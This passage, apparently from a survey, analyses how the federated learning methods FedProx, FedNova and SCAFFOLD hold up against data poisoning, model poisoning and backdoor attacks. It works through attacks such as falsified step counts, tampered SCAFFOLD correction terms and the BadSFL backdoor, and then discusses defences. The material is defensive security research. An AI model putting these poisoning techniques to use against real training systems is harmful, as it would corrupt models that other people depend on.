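Researchers have seldom tested FedProx's penalty by itself against attackers. The survey *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026) recommends evaluating FedProx and similar methods under poisoning, rather than only on non-IID data from honest clients.

#### Arbitrary updates

The clearest results concern model poisoning. In *FedGP Resilience*, Pacioni, Muller and colleagues trained classifiers on images of tissue samples and clothing, with ten clients and α = 0.2. FedAvg and FedProx both fell to nearly the accuracy of random guessing when one client sent random noise, and both also collapsed when one client reversed the sign of its updates. Under label flipping, both got worse as the number of malicious clients rose from one to three. Training lasted only five aggregation rounds, enough to reveal a collapse but too few to judge small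 differences under label flipping.

#### Flipped labels

*FedSecure* (Alkazaz, 2026) used FedProx as a baseline for detecting network intrusions. The server sampled ten of 100 clients per round for 200 rounds, and malicious clients randomly changed labels in half their data. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks detected and have a maximum of 1.

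| α | FedAvg, no attack | FedAvg, 40% malicious | FedProx, no attack | FedProx, 40% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.892 | not reported | 0.901 | 0.651 |
| 0.5 | 0.831 | below 0.3 | 0.872 | 0.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.743 | about 0.35 | 0.805 | 0.351 |

FedProx was better than FedAvg without attackers, especially on skewed data. With 40% malicious clients, it lost 0.25 at α = 1.0 and 0.45 at α = 0.1. At α = 0.1, its advantage over FedAvg disappeared. (The FedAvg figure there follows from the paper's statement that its own method, at 0.702, scored 103% higher.)

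FedProx's apparently large advantage under attack at α = 0.5 is weak evidence that it resists label flipping, because the paper's figures are hard to reconcile. They imply that FedAvg coped better with the attack when data were more skewed, although it did worse on such data without an attack. The paper also reports that FedProx scored 0.80 at α = 0.1 with 30% malicious clients, almost the same as its 0.805 without any. It describes the results as averages over five random seeds but leaves a systematic evaluation with several seeds to future work.

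Neither Alkazaz nor Pacioni and colleagues report μ, so readers can't tell how much their FedProx differed from FedAvg. At μ = 0.01 in the ten-client example, an attacker who ignores the penalty would move the model to 1.01, almost the same as under FedAvg.

#### Backdoors

Lyu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Lurking in the shadows*, compared FedAvg and FedProx under six backdoor attacks with 10% of clients malicious. Honest clients fine-tuned the global model on their own clean data before testing, so the results describe these personalised models. Averaged over the six attacks, the success rates were nearly equal:

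| Dataset | FedAvg | FedProx |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57.2% | 59.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.0% | 75.3% |
| N-BaIoT (network traffic) | 83.1% | 83.3% |

On CIFAR-10, the largest gap between FedAvg and FedProx came from Neurotoxin, an attack that places its backdoor in parameters that honest clients rarely change. The attack succeeded 47.3% of the time under FedAvg and 56.6% under FedProx. This might be because honest clients send smaller updates under FedProx, but there was almost no gap on the other two datasets.

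One of the six attacks keeps the malicious model close to the global model to get past defences. On CIFAR-10 with FedAvg, it succeeded 44.5% of the time, compared with 43.7% for a basic attack without this restriction. A model can therefore contain a backdoor and still be close to the global model, which is a problem for any method that relies on distance alone.

Combining FedProx with a robust aggregation rule gave no consistent benefit either. With Multi-Krum at the server, the basic attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded 34.5% of the time under FedAvg and 15.9% under FedProx. On N-BaIoT, it succeeded more often under FedProx (14.8%) than under FedAvg (10.4%).

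## FedNova and its correction for unequal local work

FedNova rescales clients' updates before averaging them, so that a client doesn't gain influence by taking more local steps. It leaves local training unchanged, whereas FedProx changes the loss that clients minimise. FedNova's correction also limits an attacker who takes many steps and reports them truthfully. But it relies on each client to report its own step count, and a false count can give an attacker more influence than it would have under FedAvg.

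### The rule

If every client passes through its data $E$ times in batches of $B$, client $k$, which has $n_k$ samples, takes about $\tau_k=En_k/B$ steps. Wang and colleagues, who proposed FedNova, ran a CIFAR-10 experiment in which 16 clients made two passes each and took between 16 and 408 steps. FedAvg weights each update by the client's sample count, and at small learning rates the update itself grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. A client's influence therefore grows roughly with the square of its amount of data, so the largest client, with about 25.5 times as much data as the smallest, has about 650 times its influence.

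FedNova removes the second effect:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\tau_{\text{eff}}\sum_k p_k\,\frac{\Delta_k}{\tau_k}$$

Here $p_k$ is the client's share of the examples. Dividing by the client's step count $\tau_k$ turns each update into an average movement per step. Multiplying by the effective step count $\tau_{\text{eff}}$ restores the result to the size of a normal round. By default $\tau_{\text{eff}}$ is the weighted average of the clients' step counts, $\sum_k p_k\tau_k$, but the server can choose another value. If all clients take the same number of steps, FedNova is identical to FedAvg.

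Suppose two clients have equal amounts of data and equally steep losses, with optima at 0 and 10. The first takes 10 small steps per round and the second takes 30. FedAvg settles at 7.5, while FedNova settles at 5, the intended solution.

When clients use momentum or FedProx's penalty, FedNova divides each client's update by a coefficient that accounts for it instead of by the number of local steps. With local momentum of 0.9, the coefficient is about 13 for five steps and 410 for 50.

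FedNova improves accuracy when clients are honest. On CIFAR-10 at α = 0.1, Wang and colleagues measured 60.7% accuracy for FedAvg and 66.3% for FedNova. When clients made a random number of passes, between two and five, FedAvg reached 64.2% and FedNova 73.2%. Flower's reproduction found somewhat smaller gains, from 62.4% to 67.0% in the first setting and from 64.3% to 70.5% in the second.

### What the theorem guarantees

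Wang and colleagues prove that FedNova approaches a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, of the intended objective

$$F(w)=\sum_k p_kF_k(w)$$

With $m$ clients, $T$ rounds and an average of $\bar\tau$ steps per client, the squared gradient shrinks at a rate of order $1/\sqrt{m\bar\tau T}$. Step counts and local optimisers may differ between clients and change every round. The proof assumes that the losses are smooth, that gradients computed on small batches are right on average and not too noisy, and that clients' gradients do not differ too much. The learning rate must also be at most $1/(2L\tau_{\text{eff}})$, where $L$ bounds how quickly the gradients can change.

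As with FedProx, the theorem can cover a data poisoner that follows the procedure, but $F$ then includes that client's poisoned loss. The theorem doesn't cover a model poisoner, because the proof requires each update to be a combination of real gradients. The server still computes a weighted sum, so a single model poisoner can choose the result.

FedNova's guarantee has limits even when all clients are honest. Mitra, Jaafar and colleagues (2021), in *Linear Convergence in Federated Learning*, prove that FedNova with a constant learning rate can converge to the wrong point, even when every client takes part and computes exact gradients. Their example has two clients with losses ½(x − 3)² and (x − 50)², whose average is lowest at x = 34.3. If the clients take two and three steps respectively at a learning rate of 0.1, FedNova converges to 32.7. Clients take smaller steps as they approach their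 own optima, so their average movement per step understates their gradients at the shared model. A lower learning rate reduces the error but slows training.

### Attackers who report their steps truthfully

Suppose ten clients have equal amounts of data, and each local step moves a parameter by one unit. Nine honest clients take 5 steps each, and the attacker takes 50. The table shows how much each side contributes to the change in the global model, ignoring direction.

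| Method and the attacker's declared steps | $\tau_{\text{eff}}$ | Nine honest clients | Attacker | Attacker's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | none | 4.5 | 5.0 | 53% |
| FedNova, 50 (true) | 9.5 | 8.55 | 0.95 | 10% |
| FedNova, 1 (false) | 4.6 | 4.14 | 23.0 | 85% |
| FedNova, 1,000 (false) | 104.5 | 94.05 | 0.52 | 0.6% |

In the second row, FedNova removes the advantage of the 45 extra steps, which could matter for data poisoning. Shejwalkar and colleagues' data poisoners sent larger updates when they trained on more flipped examples. FedNova would cancel the part of that increase that comes from extra steps, but not the higher weight that comes with a larger sample count.

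The example assumes that every step has the same length. In practice, steps get shorter as a client approaches its optimum, so an attacker who tells the truth can gain under FedNova by taking *fewer* steps. To see this, take the ten clients from the FedProx example, with equally steep losses, nine honest optima at 0 and a poisoned one at 10. The average loss is lowest at 1. Honest clients now take 50 gradient steps per round, and the attacker chooses how many to take. The model settles at these values:

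| Attacker's steps | FedAvg, learning rate 0.005 | FedNova, learning rate 0.005 | FedAvg, learning rate 0.1 | FedNova, learning rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 1.11 | 0.11 | 3.58 |
| 50 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 500 | 3.15 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.11 |

At the low learning rate, an attacker gains influence under FedAvg by taking more local steps, and FedNova removes that advantage. At the high rate, extra steps gain the attacker nothing under FedAvg because 50 steps already bring a client almost to its optimum. But FedNova still divides each honest update by 50, while the attacker's single long step keeps its full size. The model then moves more than three times as far as it would under FedAvg with the attacker taking 50 steps. The high rate is outside the range covered by Wang and colleagues' theorem, but operators choose learning rates for speed and accuracy, and seldom know $L$.

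### False step counts

#### Declaring too few

In the third row of the first table, the attacker takes 50 steps but reports only one, so the server doesn't scale down the attacker's update. The attacker's share of the movement rises to 85%.

The lie can also replace the magnification that model replacement normally requires. If the honest clients take 50 steps each and the attacker declares five, the server multiplies the attacker's update by

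$$p\,\frac{\tau_{\text{eff}}}{\tau}=0.1\times\frac{45.5}{5}=0.91$$

An attacker who sends the update from the global model to a backdoored one, without scaling it up, therefore moves the global model 91% of the way there, ignoring the honest clients' contributions. Under FedAvg, the same update would move it 10% of the way. Clipping updates as they arrive wouldn't help much, because the attacker's update can have an ordinary length.

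A false step count can also push the result beyond the range of the updates that clients sent, which a false sample count cannot do. In the FedNova code of decent-bench, a package for comparing distributed optimisation methods, each client uploads its own coefficient, and the server checks only that the coefficient is positive. If the attacker in the first table declared 0.01 steps, it would contribute 2,250 units instead of 23.

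In the pseudocode by Wang and colleagues, clients divide their own updates before sending them, so an attacker can skip the division. This has the same effect as declaring one step, but the server receives a vector that is visibly too long.

#### Declaring too many

An inflated count reduces the attacker's own share but increases $\tau_{\text{eff}}$, which makes the server's step larger. In the last row of the first table, the honest clients' contribution is 11 times what it is when the attacker reports its true count.

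A false step count can make training diverge even if no client sends a harmful update. Suppose nine honest clients have the loss ½w² and take five steps at a learning rate of 0.1, so each sends −0.41w. A tenth client, the attacker, sends zero. If it declares five steps, the model moves 37% of the way to the optimum each round. If it declares 1,000, the server multiplies the average update by more than 20, and the model goes from w = 1 to −6.7, then to 45, and keeps growing in magnitude. Any declared count above 226 makes training diverge in this example. Inspecting only the updates, which are nine honest vectors and a zero, would not reveal the false count.

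Two malicious clients can combine understated and overstated step counts. Suppose eight honest clients take five steps each, one attacker takes 50 but declares one, and the other declares 1,000. The second attacker's false count raises the first attacker's contribution from 23 units to about 520.

#### What the server can check

Fixing $\tau_{\text{eff}}$ in advance removes the effect of inflated step counts. At $\tau_{\text{eff}}=5$, the zero update above is harmless no matter how many steps the attacker declares. A cap on declared counts also limits the damage, but it must allow for differences among honest clients, whose step counts differed by up to a factor of 25 in Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment.

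Neither measure stops a client from declaring too few steps. If the server required at least five, the share of the attacker who declares one would fall from 85% to 53%, the same as under FedAvg. A higher minimum would penalise clients that are slow or have little data.

If every client makes the same number of passes over its data, the server can calculate $\tau_k$ from the declared sample count $n_k$ instead of relying on the client to report it. Both $p_k$ and $\tau_k$ are then proportional to $n_k$, so the ratio $p_k/\tau_k$ is the same for all clients, and no client can raise its share by lying about either number. With ten equally large clients, a false sample count could still enlarge the common step, but at most tenfold, and not at all if the server fixes $\tau_{\text{eff}}$. However, fast clients can no longer do extra work, and allowing them to do so is one of the reasons to use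 FedNova. An attacker can also train for longer than the formula assumes without reporting it.

The server could instead clip each update after dividing it by the step count. With a limit of two units per step, the attacker who declares one step would contribute 2 of 11 units, or 18%. Combined with a fixed $\tau_{\text{eff}}$, this clipping bounds how far any client can move the global model in a round, but FedNova itself does not provide that bound.

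FedNova also makes it harder for filters to detect poisoned updates as outliers, because it encourages fast clients to train for more local epochs. *SparseFed* (2021) points out that honest updates move further apart as local epochs increase, which makes an attacker more likely to escape detection. Dividing each update by its client's step count brings the lengths of honest updates closer together, but their directions still differ, and the filter would depend on counts that an attacker can falsify.

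The method in *Efficient Federated Learning against Byzantine Attacks and Data Heterogeneity* (2024), which is meant to withstand Byzantine clients, uses a different kind of normalisation from FedNova. It divides each gradient by its own length before aggregating. The server can measure that length itself, so an attacker in the first table would have a 10% share whatever it declared.

### The claim that FedNova resists poisoning

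*Towards Robust Federated Learning* (Soubih, Lahmer and colleagues, 2025) provides the direct experimental support for FedNova, reporting that it is more resilient to poisoning than FedAvg. The researchers trained MobileNetV2, a compact image classifier, on BloodMNIST, a set of small blood-cell images in eight classes. Five of 50 clients took part in each of 100 rounds. Fifteen of the 50 were malicious and flipped labels, at a "poison concentration" of 0.8. The researchers split the data at α = 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, and also tried giving each client only seven, four or two classes. Under attack, FedNova was more accurate than FedAvg, and its lead grew as the data became more skewed.

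FedNova also had the highest accuracy without an attack, so the relevant comparison is how much accuracy each method lost under attack. Soubih and colleagues present their results only as charts, so these losses can't be compared precisely.

Chance could also explain part of a gap. With 15 malicious clients among 50 and five selected per round, attackers form a majority in about 15% of rounds and are absent from another 15%. Soubih and colleagues average accuracy over the last ten rounds and mention no repeated runs, so a few unlucky draws near the end could change the ranking.

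A more basic doubt is whether the method they tested was FedNova at all. The paper prints its rule as

$$\theta_t=\sum_k\frac{\tau_k}{\sum_j\tau_j}\,\theta^k_t$$

where $\theta^k_t$ is client $k$'s model. This gives *more* weight to clients that take more steps, whereas FedNova divides by the step count. The documentation of Plato, a federated learning framework, confirms that the official FedNova code multiplies updates by $\tau_{\text{eff}}/\tau_k$. Under the printed formula, the attacker with 50 steps in the first table would supply 92% of the movement, compared with 53% under FedAvg and 10% under FedNova.

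If all clients made the same number of passes through their data, the printed weights would equal the clients' shares of the examples, and the formula would be the same as FedAvg's. Any difference between the two methods would then have to come from chance or another setting. The paper's explanation doesn't make clear which formula the experiments used, since it says FedNova adjusts each client's contribution "in proportion to" its computing power and data size. The experiments may still have used the correct rule, because the misprint may be only in the text and not in the code. Soubih and colleagues name a public code repository, and what their result shows about FedNova depends on which formula that code applies.

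Even with the right formula, the test covers only a weak attacker, who flips labels and doesn't know how the server combines updates. Soubih and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine more sophisticated poisoning. They did not test backdoors or false step counts, although reporting false step counts is the obvious adaptive attack on FedNova.

They also conclude that the number of malicious clients matters more than how heavily each one poisons its data (the concentration). But the tests that varied the number of attackers also reached a higher share of flipped labels, which could explain greater damage in those tests. They went up to half the clients at a concentration of 0.8, so about 40% of all training examples had flipped labels. The tests that varied the concentration kept 30% of clients malicious, so at most about 24% of all examples had flipped labels.

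Few experiments test FedNova under attack, partly because researchers build most attacks and defences around simpler methods. *Blades* (2022), a benchmark suite for Byzantine attacks, gives this as its reason for concentrating on FedAvg and on FedSGD, in which clients send a single gradient. Tests in which every client takes the same number of steps cannot show how FedNova's correction affects resistance to poisoning, because FedNova is then identical to FedAvg.

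## SCAFFOLD and its shared correction terms

SCAFFOLD relies on each client to truthfully report a vector with as many entries as the model has parameters, whereas FedNova relies on each client for only one number. The server sends a running average of these vectors to the other clients, which removes client drift when every client is honest. But one false vector can push every honest client in the attacker's direction, even if the server discards the attacker's model update, and the effect can continue after the attacker has left.

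### How the correction works

The server keeps a global model $x$ and a global correction $c$. Each client $i$ keeps its own correction $c_i$ from round to round, and all corrections start at zero. In each local step, the client computes a gradient $g$ on a batch of its data and moves its local model $y$ by

$$y\leftarrow y-\eta\,(g-c_i+c)$$

where η is the local step size. The client's correction $c_i$ estimates its own usual gradient, and $c$ estimates the average over all clients. Subtracting one and adding the other replaces the pull of the client's own data with the pull of everyone's. If all corrections stay at zero, SCAFFOLD is FedAvg.

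After $K$ local steps, the client updates its correction in one of two ways:

- Option I sets $c_i$ to the client's gradient at the global model it received, which takes an extra pass over its data.
- Option II sets $c_i$ to $c_i-c+(x-y)/(K\eta)$. For an honest client, this equals the average of the gradients it has just computed, so it costs almost nothing.

The client then sends its model update and the change in its correction, $\Delta c_i$. The server averages the model updates as in FedAvg and adds the changes to the global correction:

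$$c\leftarrow c+\frac1N\sum_i\Delta c_i$$

The sum runs over the clients selected in that round, while $N$ counts all clients.

In the earlier drift example with clients A and B, the average loss is lowest at $x=1$. The clients' gradients there are −9 and 9, so $c_A=-9$, $c_B=9$ and $c=0$. Client A's corrected gradient is −9 + 9 + 0 = 0, and client B's is 9 − 9 + 0 = 0, so neither client moves away from $x=1$, however many local steps it takes. FedAvg with ten local steps settles at $x=3.94$.

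Karimireddy and colleagues tested SCAFFOLD on handwritten characters that they had sorted by label and divided among 100 honest clients. With five passes over the data per round, a linear classifier reached 50% accuracy in 152 rounds under SCAFFOLD and 428 under FedAvg. FedProx had not reached 50% after 1,000 rounds. For a small neural network, SCAFFOLD's best accuracy was 80.1%, slightly higher than FedAvg's 78.7%.

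### What the convergence theorem assumes

For strongly convex losses, Karimireddy and colleagues prove that SCAFFOLD brings the expected error below ε in a number of rounds of order

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu KS\epsilon}+\frac{\beta}{\mu}+\frac NS$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here $S$ is the number of clients per round, σ² is the noise in the gradients, and μ and β are lower and upper limits on the losses' curvature. No term measures how much clients' data differ, whereas the corresponding bound for FedAvg has one. The theorem requires small local steps, with η at most $1/(81\beta K\eta_g)$, where $\eta_g$ is the server learning rate.

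The proof also assumes that every client follows the algorithm, so each $c_i$ is an estimate of that client's gradient. As with FedProx and FedNova, a data poisoner can satisfy this assumption, and the theorem then applies to an average loss that includes the poisoned client's. In the FedProx example where the poisoned client's loss is four times as steep as the others, SCAFFOLD settles at the minimum of that average, 3.08, while FedAvg with ten local steps at η = 0.1 settles at 1.45.

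Deep networks often break the theorem's conditions even when every client is honest. *How Edge of Stability Hinders SCAFFOLD in Federated Optimization* (Khandelwal, Crawshaw and Liu, 2026) reports that SCAFFOLD doesn't usually outperform FedAvg in deep learning. In the paper's experiments, the sharpness of the loss (its largest curvature) rose during training, then levelled off at a value that depended mainly on the learning rate. In one run with eight clients and η = 0.005, it reached about 1,250. With the paper's usual 32 local steps, the theorem's condition for non-convex losses would require a curvature below about 0.1. The theorem's constants are probably too cautious, but are unlikely to be off by a factor of 10,000. As sharpness rose, SCAFFOLD's estimate of the global gradient got worse, while FedAvg's updates were much less affected.

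*Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025) finds that the corrections also fail to remove a small bias that noisy gradients leave in the global model.

### A false correction reaches every client

Suppose a malicious client falsifies its report so that $c$ rises by $d$. In the next round, every honest client adds $d$ to each of its corrected gradients. Over $K$ local steps this moves its model by an extra

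$$-\eta Kd$$

provided that its gradients barely change during the round. With 20 clients, $K=10$ and η = 0.1, the attacker adds 20 to its reported change for some parameter. The server divides by 20, so $c$ rises by 1, and every honest client's value for that parameter ends the round lower by 1.

A defence that compares model updates, such as Krum or the median, cannot remove this shift. All 19 honest updates contain it, so the distances between them stay the same and discarding the attacker's update doesn't help. If the attacker instead added −20 to its model update, plain averaging would also lower the parameter by 1, but only once, and a filter could catch the altered update.

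If the server weights clients by sample count, a malicious client can shift the shared correction term $c$ with a smaller false change by also overstating how many examples it has. *Federated brain tumor segmentation* (2024) describes a version of SCAFFOLD with this weighting, for hospitals with different amounts of data. A client that falsely claims 91% of all examples would need to add only 1.1 to its change, instead of 20, to raise $c$ by 1.

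SCAFFOLD clients don't need to send corrections separately. *Stochastic Controlled Averaging for Federated Learning with Communication Compression* (2023) gives an equivalent version in which each client sends one vector, $(x-y)/(K\eta)-c$, and the server calculates both the new model and the new $c$ from it. This prevents a client from sending a normal model update with a false correction. The server still has to filter the vector, because an attacker could otherwise use it to corrupt both the model and $c$.

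### Why the shift persists

The server only ever adds changes to $c$. As long as clients report their changes truthfully, the gap between $c$ and the average of the clients' own corrections therefore stays constant:

$$c^{\text{new}}-\frac1N\sum_i c_i^{\text{new}}=c-\frac1N\sum_i c_i$$

The gap starts at zero. A single false report changes it to $d$, and honest training never closes it. The same equation holds when the server selects only some clients per round, because the corrections of absent clients don't change.

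Suppose all 20 clients take part in every round, and each client's loss has curvature 1. The honest clients' optima differ but average 0, the attacker's optimum is also 0, and the model has already converged to 0. The attacker then raises $c$ by 1 with a single false report and leaves. The table compares the effect on the model under the standard rule with the effect when the server recalculates $c$ each round as the average of the clients' latest corrections.

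| Rounds since the false report | Model if the server adds changes to $c$ | Model if the server recalculates $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.65 | −0.65 |
| 2 | −0.88 | −0.23 |
| 3 | −0.96 | −0.08 |
| 5 | −0.99 | −0.01 |
| 100 | −1.00 | 0.00 |

The model moves by 0.65 rather than 1 in the first round because the honest gradients oppose the movement as it happens. Under the standard rule it then converges to −1. There, the honest clients' average gradient is −1 and the false shift is +1, which add up to $c=0$. Each client's own gradient equals its $c_i$, so no client moves the model. This displacement is permanent, whereas FedAdam's stall after a poisoned round lasted about 1,400 rounds in the earlier example.

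More generally, the model settles where the honest clients' average gradient equals $-d$. That gradient may be small at a backdoored model that classifies ordinary inputs well, so a small false shift $d$ might be enough to keep training near that model.

Khandelwal and colleagues describe SCAFFOLD with the recalculated average, which limits the damage to the period when the attacker takes part and a short recovery afterward. But if the server selects only some clients per round, it has to store the latest correction from every absent client. A server using the standard rule could instead keep a running total of each client's reported changes and, if it later identifies an attacker, subtract that client's total from $c$.

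### Following the procedure or skipping the correction

An attacker doesn't have to fabricate a vector. In an example with 20 clients whose losses are equally steep, 19 have their optimum at 0 and one poisoned client has its optimum at 10. Each client takes ten local steps per round with step size η = 0.1, and the poisoned client leaves after round 30.

| Method and attacker | Model after 10 rounds | After 30 rounds | After 100 rounds |
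|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| SCAFFOLD, attacker applies the correction | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| SCAFFOLD, attacker skips the correction | 2.82 | 6.30 | 6.30 |

An attacker that poisons its data but follows the procedure has no more influence under SCAFFOLD than under FedAvg while it participates. After it leaves, FedAvg recovers but SCAFFOLD doesn't. *Differentially Private Federated Learning on Heterogeneous Data* (2021) explains that each $c_i$ approaches the client's gradient at the optimum, and $c$ approximates the average of these gradients. A departed client's last gradient stays in that average, so the poisoned data can keep affecting the model. This persistence is useful when an honest client is absent for a few rounds, because the model keeps taking its data into account.

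In the last row, the attacker trains on its poisoned data without the correction, then reports its change with the usual Option II formula. For an honest client, that formula gives the difference between its new average gradient and its old $c_i$. These differences cancel over time, so each client's gradient counts only once in $c$. For the attacker, which skipped the correction, the formula gives the difference between its gradient and $c$, so its pull builds up in $c$ each round. In this example, the buildup exactly cancels the honest clients' pull back towards 0. Each round then adds a twentieth of the attacker's update to the model, which would eventually reach 10.

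The exact cancellation depends on equal curvatures and a single parameter. In a deep network, where $c$ estimates the global gradient poorly, the effect could be weaker or more erratic.

### BadSFL

*Mind the Cost of Scaffold!* (ICCV 2025) describes BadSFL as the first backdoor attack aimed at SCAFFOLD. An earlier version, *BadSFL* (Han, Lan and colleagues, 2024), sets out the algorithm. The attacker generates synthetic examples of classes it lacks, so that its poisoned model stays accurate on ordinary images. It also uses the shared correction term $c$ to predict how the global model will change, and trains the backdoor to work in both the current and predicted models.

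The experiments used 20 clients, with half selected each round. Han and colleagues sorted the images by label, split them into 200 groups and assigned these to clients at random. The attacker was active from round 10 to round 40 of 100. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, BadSFL's backdoor accuracy (the attack success rate) rose above 80% within ten rounds and was still above 90% at round 100. The baseline attacks fell below 50% after round 60, about 20 rounds after the attacker left. BadSFL lasted at least 60 rounds after the attacker left, as its backdoor had not faded when the experiment ended.

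The synthetic examples helped ordinary accuracy, which was around 55% on CIFAR-10 with them and below 25% in the baseline attack. BadSFL also remained effective against four defences, including adding noise for privacy and removing little-used parts of the network.

These results show that BadSFL works better against SCAFFOLD than older attacks do. Every attack in the comparison was run against SCAFFOLD, so the results don't establish that SCAFFOLD is more vulnerable than FedAvg. Lyu and colleagues tested both methods against the same backdoor attacks, and which one resisted them better depended on the dataset and the attack.

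Han and colleagues argue that SCAFFOLD's correction weakens an attacker who applies it, which is some evidence of accidental resistance to poisoning. But an attacker controls its own training and can leave the correction out, as BadSFL does.

The two versions of the paper explain the attack differently. The ICCV abstract presents tampering with the correction as the core idea and says this turns honest clients into "unwitting accomplices". In the 2024 algorithm, the attacker uses $c$ mainly for its forecast and computes the change it reports with the standard formula, which the paper describes as conforming to the protocol. The 20-client example suggests that both accounts could be right, because the standard formula yields a false correction when the attacker has skipped the correction in training.

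The 2024 experiments do not isolate this effect, however, and other parts of the set-up could also explain why the backdoor lasted:

- On CIFAR-10, the attacker trained with a learning rate of 0.05 and honest clients with 0.001. Honest clients that take small steps are slow to overwrite any backdoor.
- The attack was designed for durability through its forecast. As printed, though, the formula looks ahead by ten local steps, not the ten rounds that the paper describes, so the forecast may contribute less than intended.

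### What robust versions had to add

To defend against false reports, the server can apply a robust aggregation rule to the reported changes in $c_i$ as well as to the model updates. This can bias the model even without an attacker, because a client updates its own $c_i$ whether or not the server accepts the change. Suppose an honest client with unusual data reports a change of 4 and the server rejects it as an outlier. With 20 clients, $c$ is then 4/20 = 0.2 too low from that round on. In the example where the model should settle at 0, it settles at 0.2 instead.

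Clipping the changes has a similar weakness. If the limit is $C$, an attacker can still add $C/20$ to $c$ in every round. That adds up to 1.5$C$ over 30 rounds, so limiting each report doesn't limit the total. The server can avoid both problems by collecting each client's full correction and recomputing a robust average every round. But on non-IID data, that average may still leave out honest clients with unusual data.

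*Differentially Private Federated Learning on Heterogeneous Data* adds clipping and random noise to SCAFFOLD to protect privacy. These steps don't reliably stop poisoning because the clients apply them, so a malicious client can skip them, just as it can skip FedProx's penalty.

The methods closest to SCAFFOLD that have proofs against Byzantine clients also use variance reduction. With one client per round, one local step and exact gradients, SCAFFOLD with Option I is the same as SAGA, an older method. *Federated Variance-Reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent with Robustness to Byzantine Attacks* (2019) combines SAGA with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the clients' vectors. Random noise within each honest client's gradients can hide a malicious gradient, and SAGA reduces that noise. If fewer than half the clients are Byzantine, the combined method provably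 converges to a neighbourhood of the optimum, and the size of that neighbourhood depends on the number of attackers. The method does not correct the drift between clients that take many local steps.

*Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once* (2023) argues that a robust aggregation rule alone is not enough to prove robustness. Its method also uses variance reduction and clips the differences between successive gradients. The clipping limits the damage when the server happens to select mostly attackers.

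Methods that aim to handle both client drift and attackers tend to rely on the server having trusted data, which SCAFFOLD does not need. In *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) first propose a drift correction that pulls each client's update towards a shared reference direction. They then make it withstand Byzantine clients by having the server compute that direction from its own vetted dataset. They prove convergence with non-IID data, client sampling and Byzantine attacks.

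*Bant* (Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, 2026) weights each client's gradient by how much it lowers the loss on trial data held by the server. The method needs only one reliably honest client, but the trial data have to resemble the clients' data.

*FoggyTrust* (Rassou and Gonzalez, 2026) groups clients with similar data and gives each group an intermediate server, which has its own trusted dataset and filters updates with FLTrust. SCAFFOLD then corrects drift between the groups. Only the intermediate servers exchange correction terms, so malicious clients cannot submit false ones.

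On CIFAR-10, this version scored best among the methods Rassou and Gonzalez compared without an attack and under two of the four attacks they tried. On MNIST, replacing FedAvg with SCAFFOLD between the groups brought no improvement. The protection comes from FLTrust and the trusted data, and each of the ten groups needed 100 trusted examples. When Rassou and Gonzalez divided 100 examples among all ten groups in a FedAvg version, accuracy on MNIST without an attack fell from 96.3% to 78.8%. The experiments also grouped clients by their most common label, which a real operator may not know. On wildlife photographs from three African regions, plain FedAvg was more accurate than FoggyTrust even under attack.

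## Five averaging methods and a class-masking rule under the same attacks

Most studies that attack FedProx, FedNova or SCAFFOLD compare just one of them with FedAvg. Each study uses its own datasets and attackers, so we can't rank the methods from their results. Arazzi and colleagues ran all four methods under the same attacks, together with unweighted averaging and a new rule that masks parts of each client's model. None of the existing methods resisted the attacks consistently. The masking rule almost removed the backdoor when one client in ten was malicious, but its models collapsed when three in ten were.

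### The set-up

Arazzi and colleagues split CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and FashionMNIST among ten clients, each at α = 0.125, 0.3 and 0.5. The clients trained ResNet-18, a common image classifier, from random starting values for 100 rounds, with ten passes through their data per round. Unweighted averaging ignores sample counts. FedProx used a penalty of μ = 0.01, weak enough to make it nearly the same as FedAvg.

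Even without attackers, the methods for non-IID data made little difference. FedAvg was the most accurate of the five averaging methods on CIFAR-10 at every α, and FedProx, FedNova and SCAFFOLD never beat it by more than about one point on any dataset.

In the backdoor tests, malicious clients added small pixel patterns to 20% of their images and trained on them. The attack is distributed, meaning that different clients plant different patterns, and it uses four patterns in total. However, the tests had only one or three malicious clients, and Arazzi and colleagues don't explain how these clients divided the four patterns among themselves. They also don't say whether their attack success rates (ASR) include images that already belong to the target class.

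All the attackers poisoned their data and then trained normally, so the results don't cover clients that send arbitrary updates or lie about sample counts, step counts or correction terms. For example, no experiment tested SCAFFOLD against BadSFL, the backdoor attack that exploits SCAFFOLD's correction terms.

### Three malicious clients

With three malicious clients, the backdoor worked under every averaging method. The table gives ASR in per cent.

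| Dataset | α | Unweighted | FedAvg | FedProx | FedNova | SCAFFOLD | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.125 | 82.9 | 84.8 | 84.1 | 87.1 | 80.6 | SCAFFOLD |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.3 | 84.0 | 77.3 | 84.2 | 86.0 | 82.1 | FedAvg |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 84.5 | 87.0 | 87.4 | 83.1 | 83.1 | FedNova |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.125 | 60.1 | 49.9 | 54.0 | 56.1 | 44.1 | SCAFFOLD |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.3 | 55.1 | 42.0 | 49.6 | 51.5 | 72.2 | FedAvg |
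| CIFAR-100 | 0.5 | 78.0 | 75.4 | 75.5 | 76.2 | 76.3 | FedAvg |
| FashionMNIST | 0.125 | 97.8 | 91.7 | 90.3 | 97.4 | 95.6 | FedProx |
| FashionMNIST | 0.3 | 99.1 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 99.7 | Unweighted |
| FashionMNIST | 0.5 | 98.6 | 98.0 | 98.3 | 96.6 | 98.0 | FedNova |

The rates ranged from 77% to 87% on CIFAR-10 and from 42% to 78% on CIFAR-100, and they exceeded 90% on FashionMNIST. Accuracy on ordinary images usually fell by less than five points.

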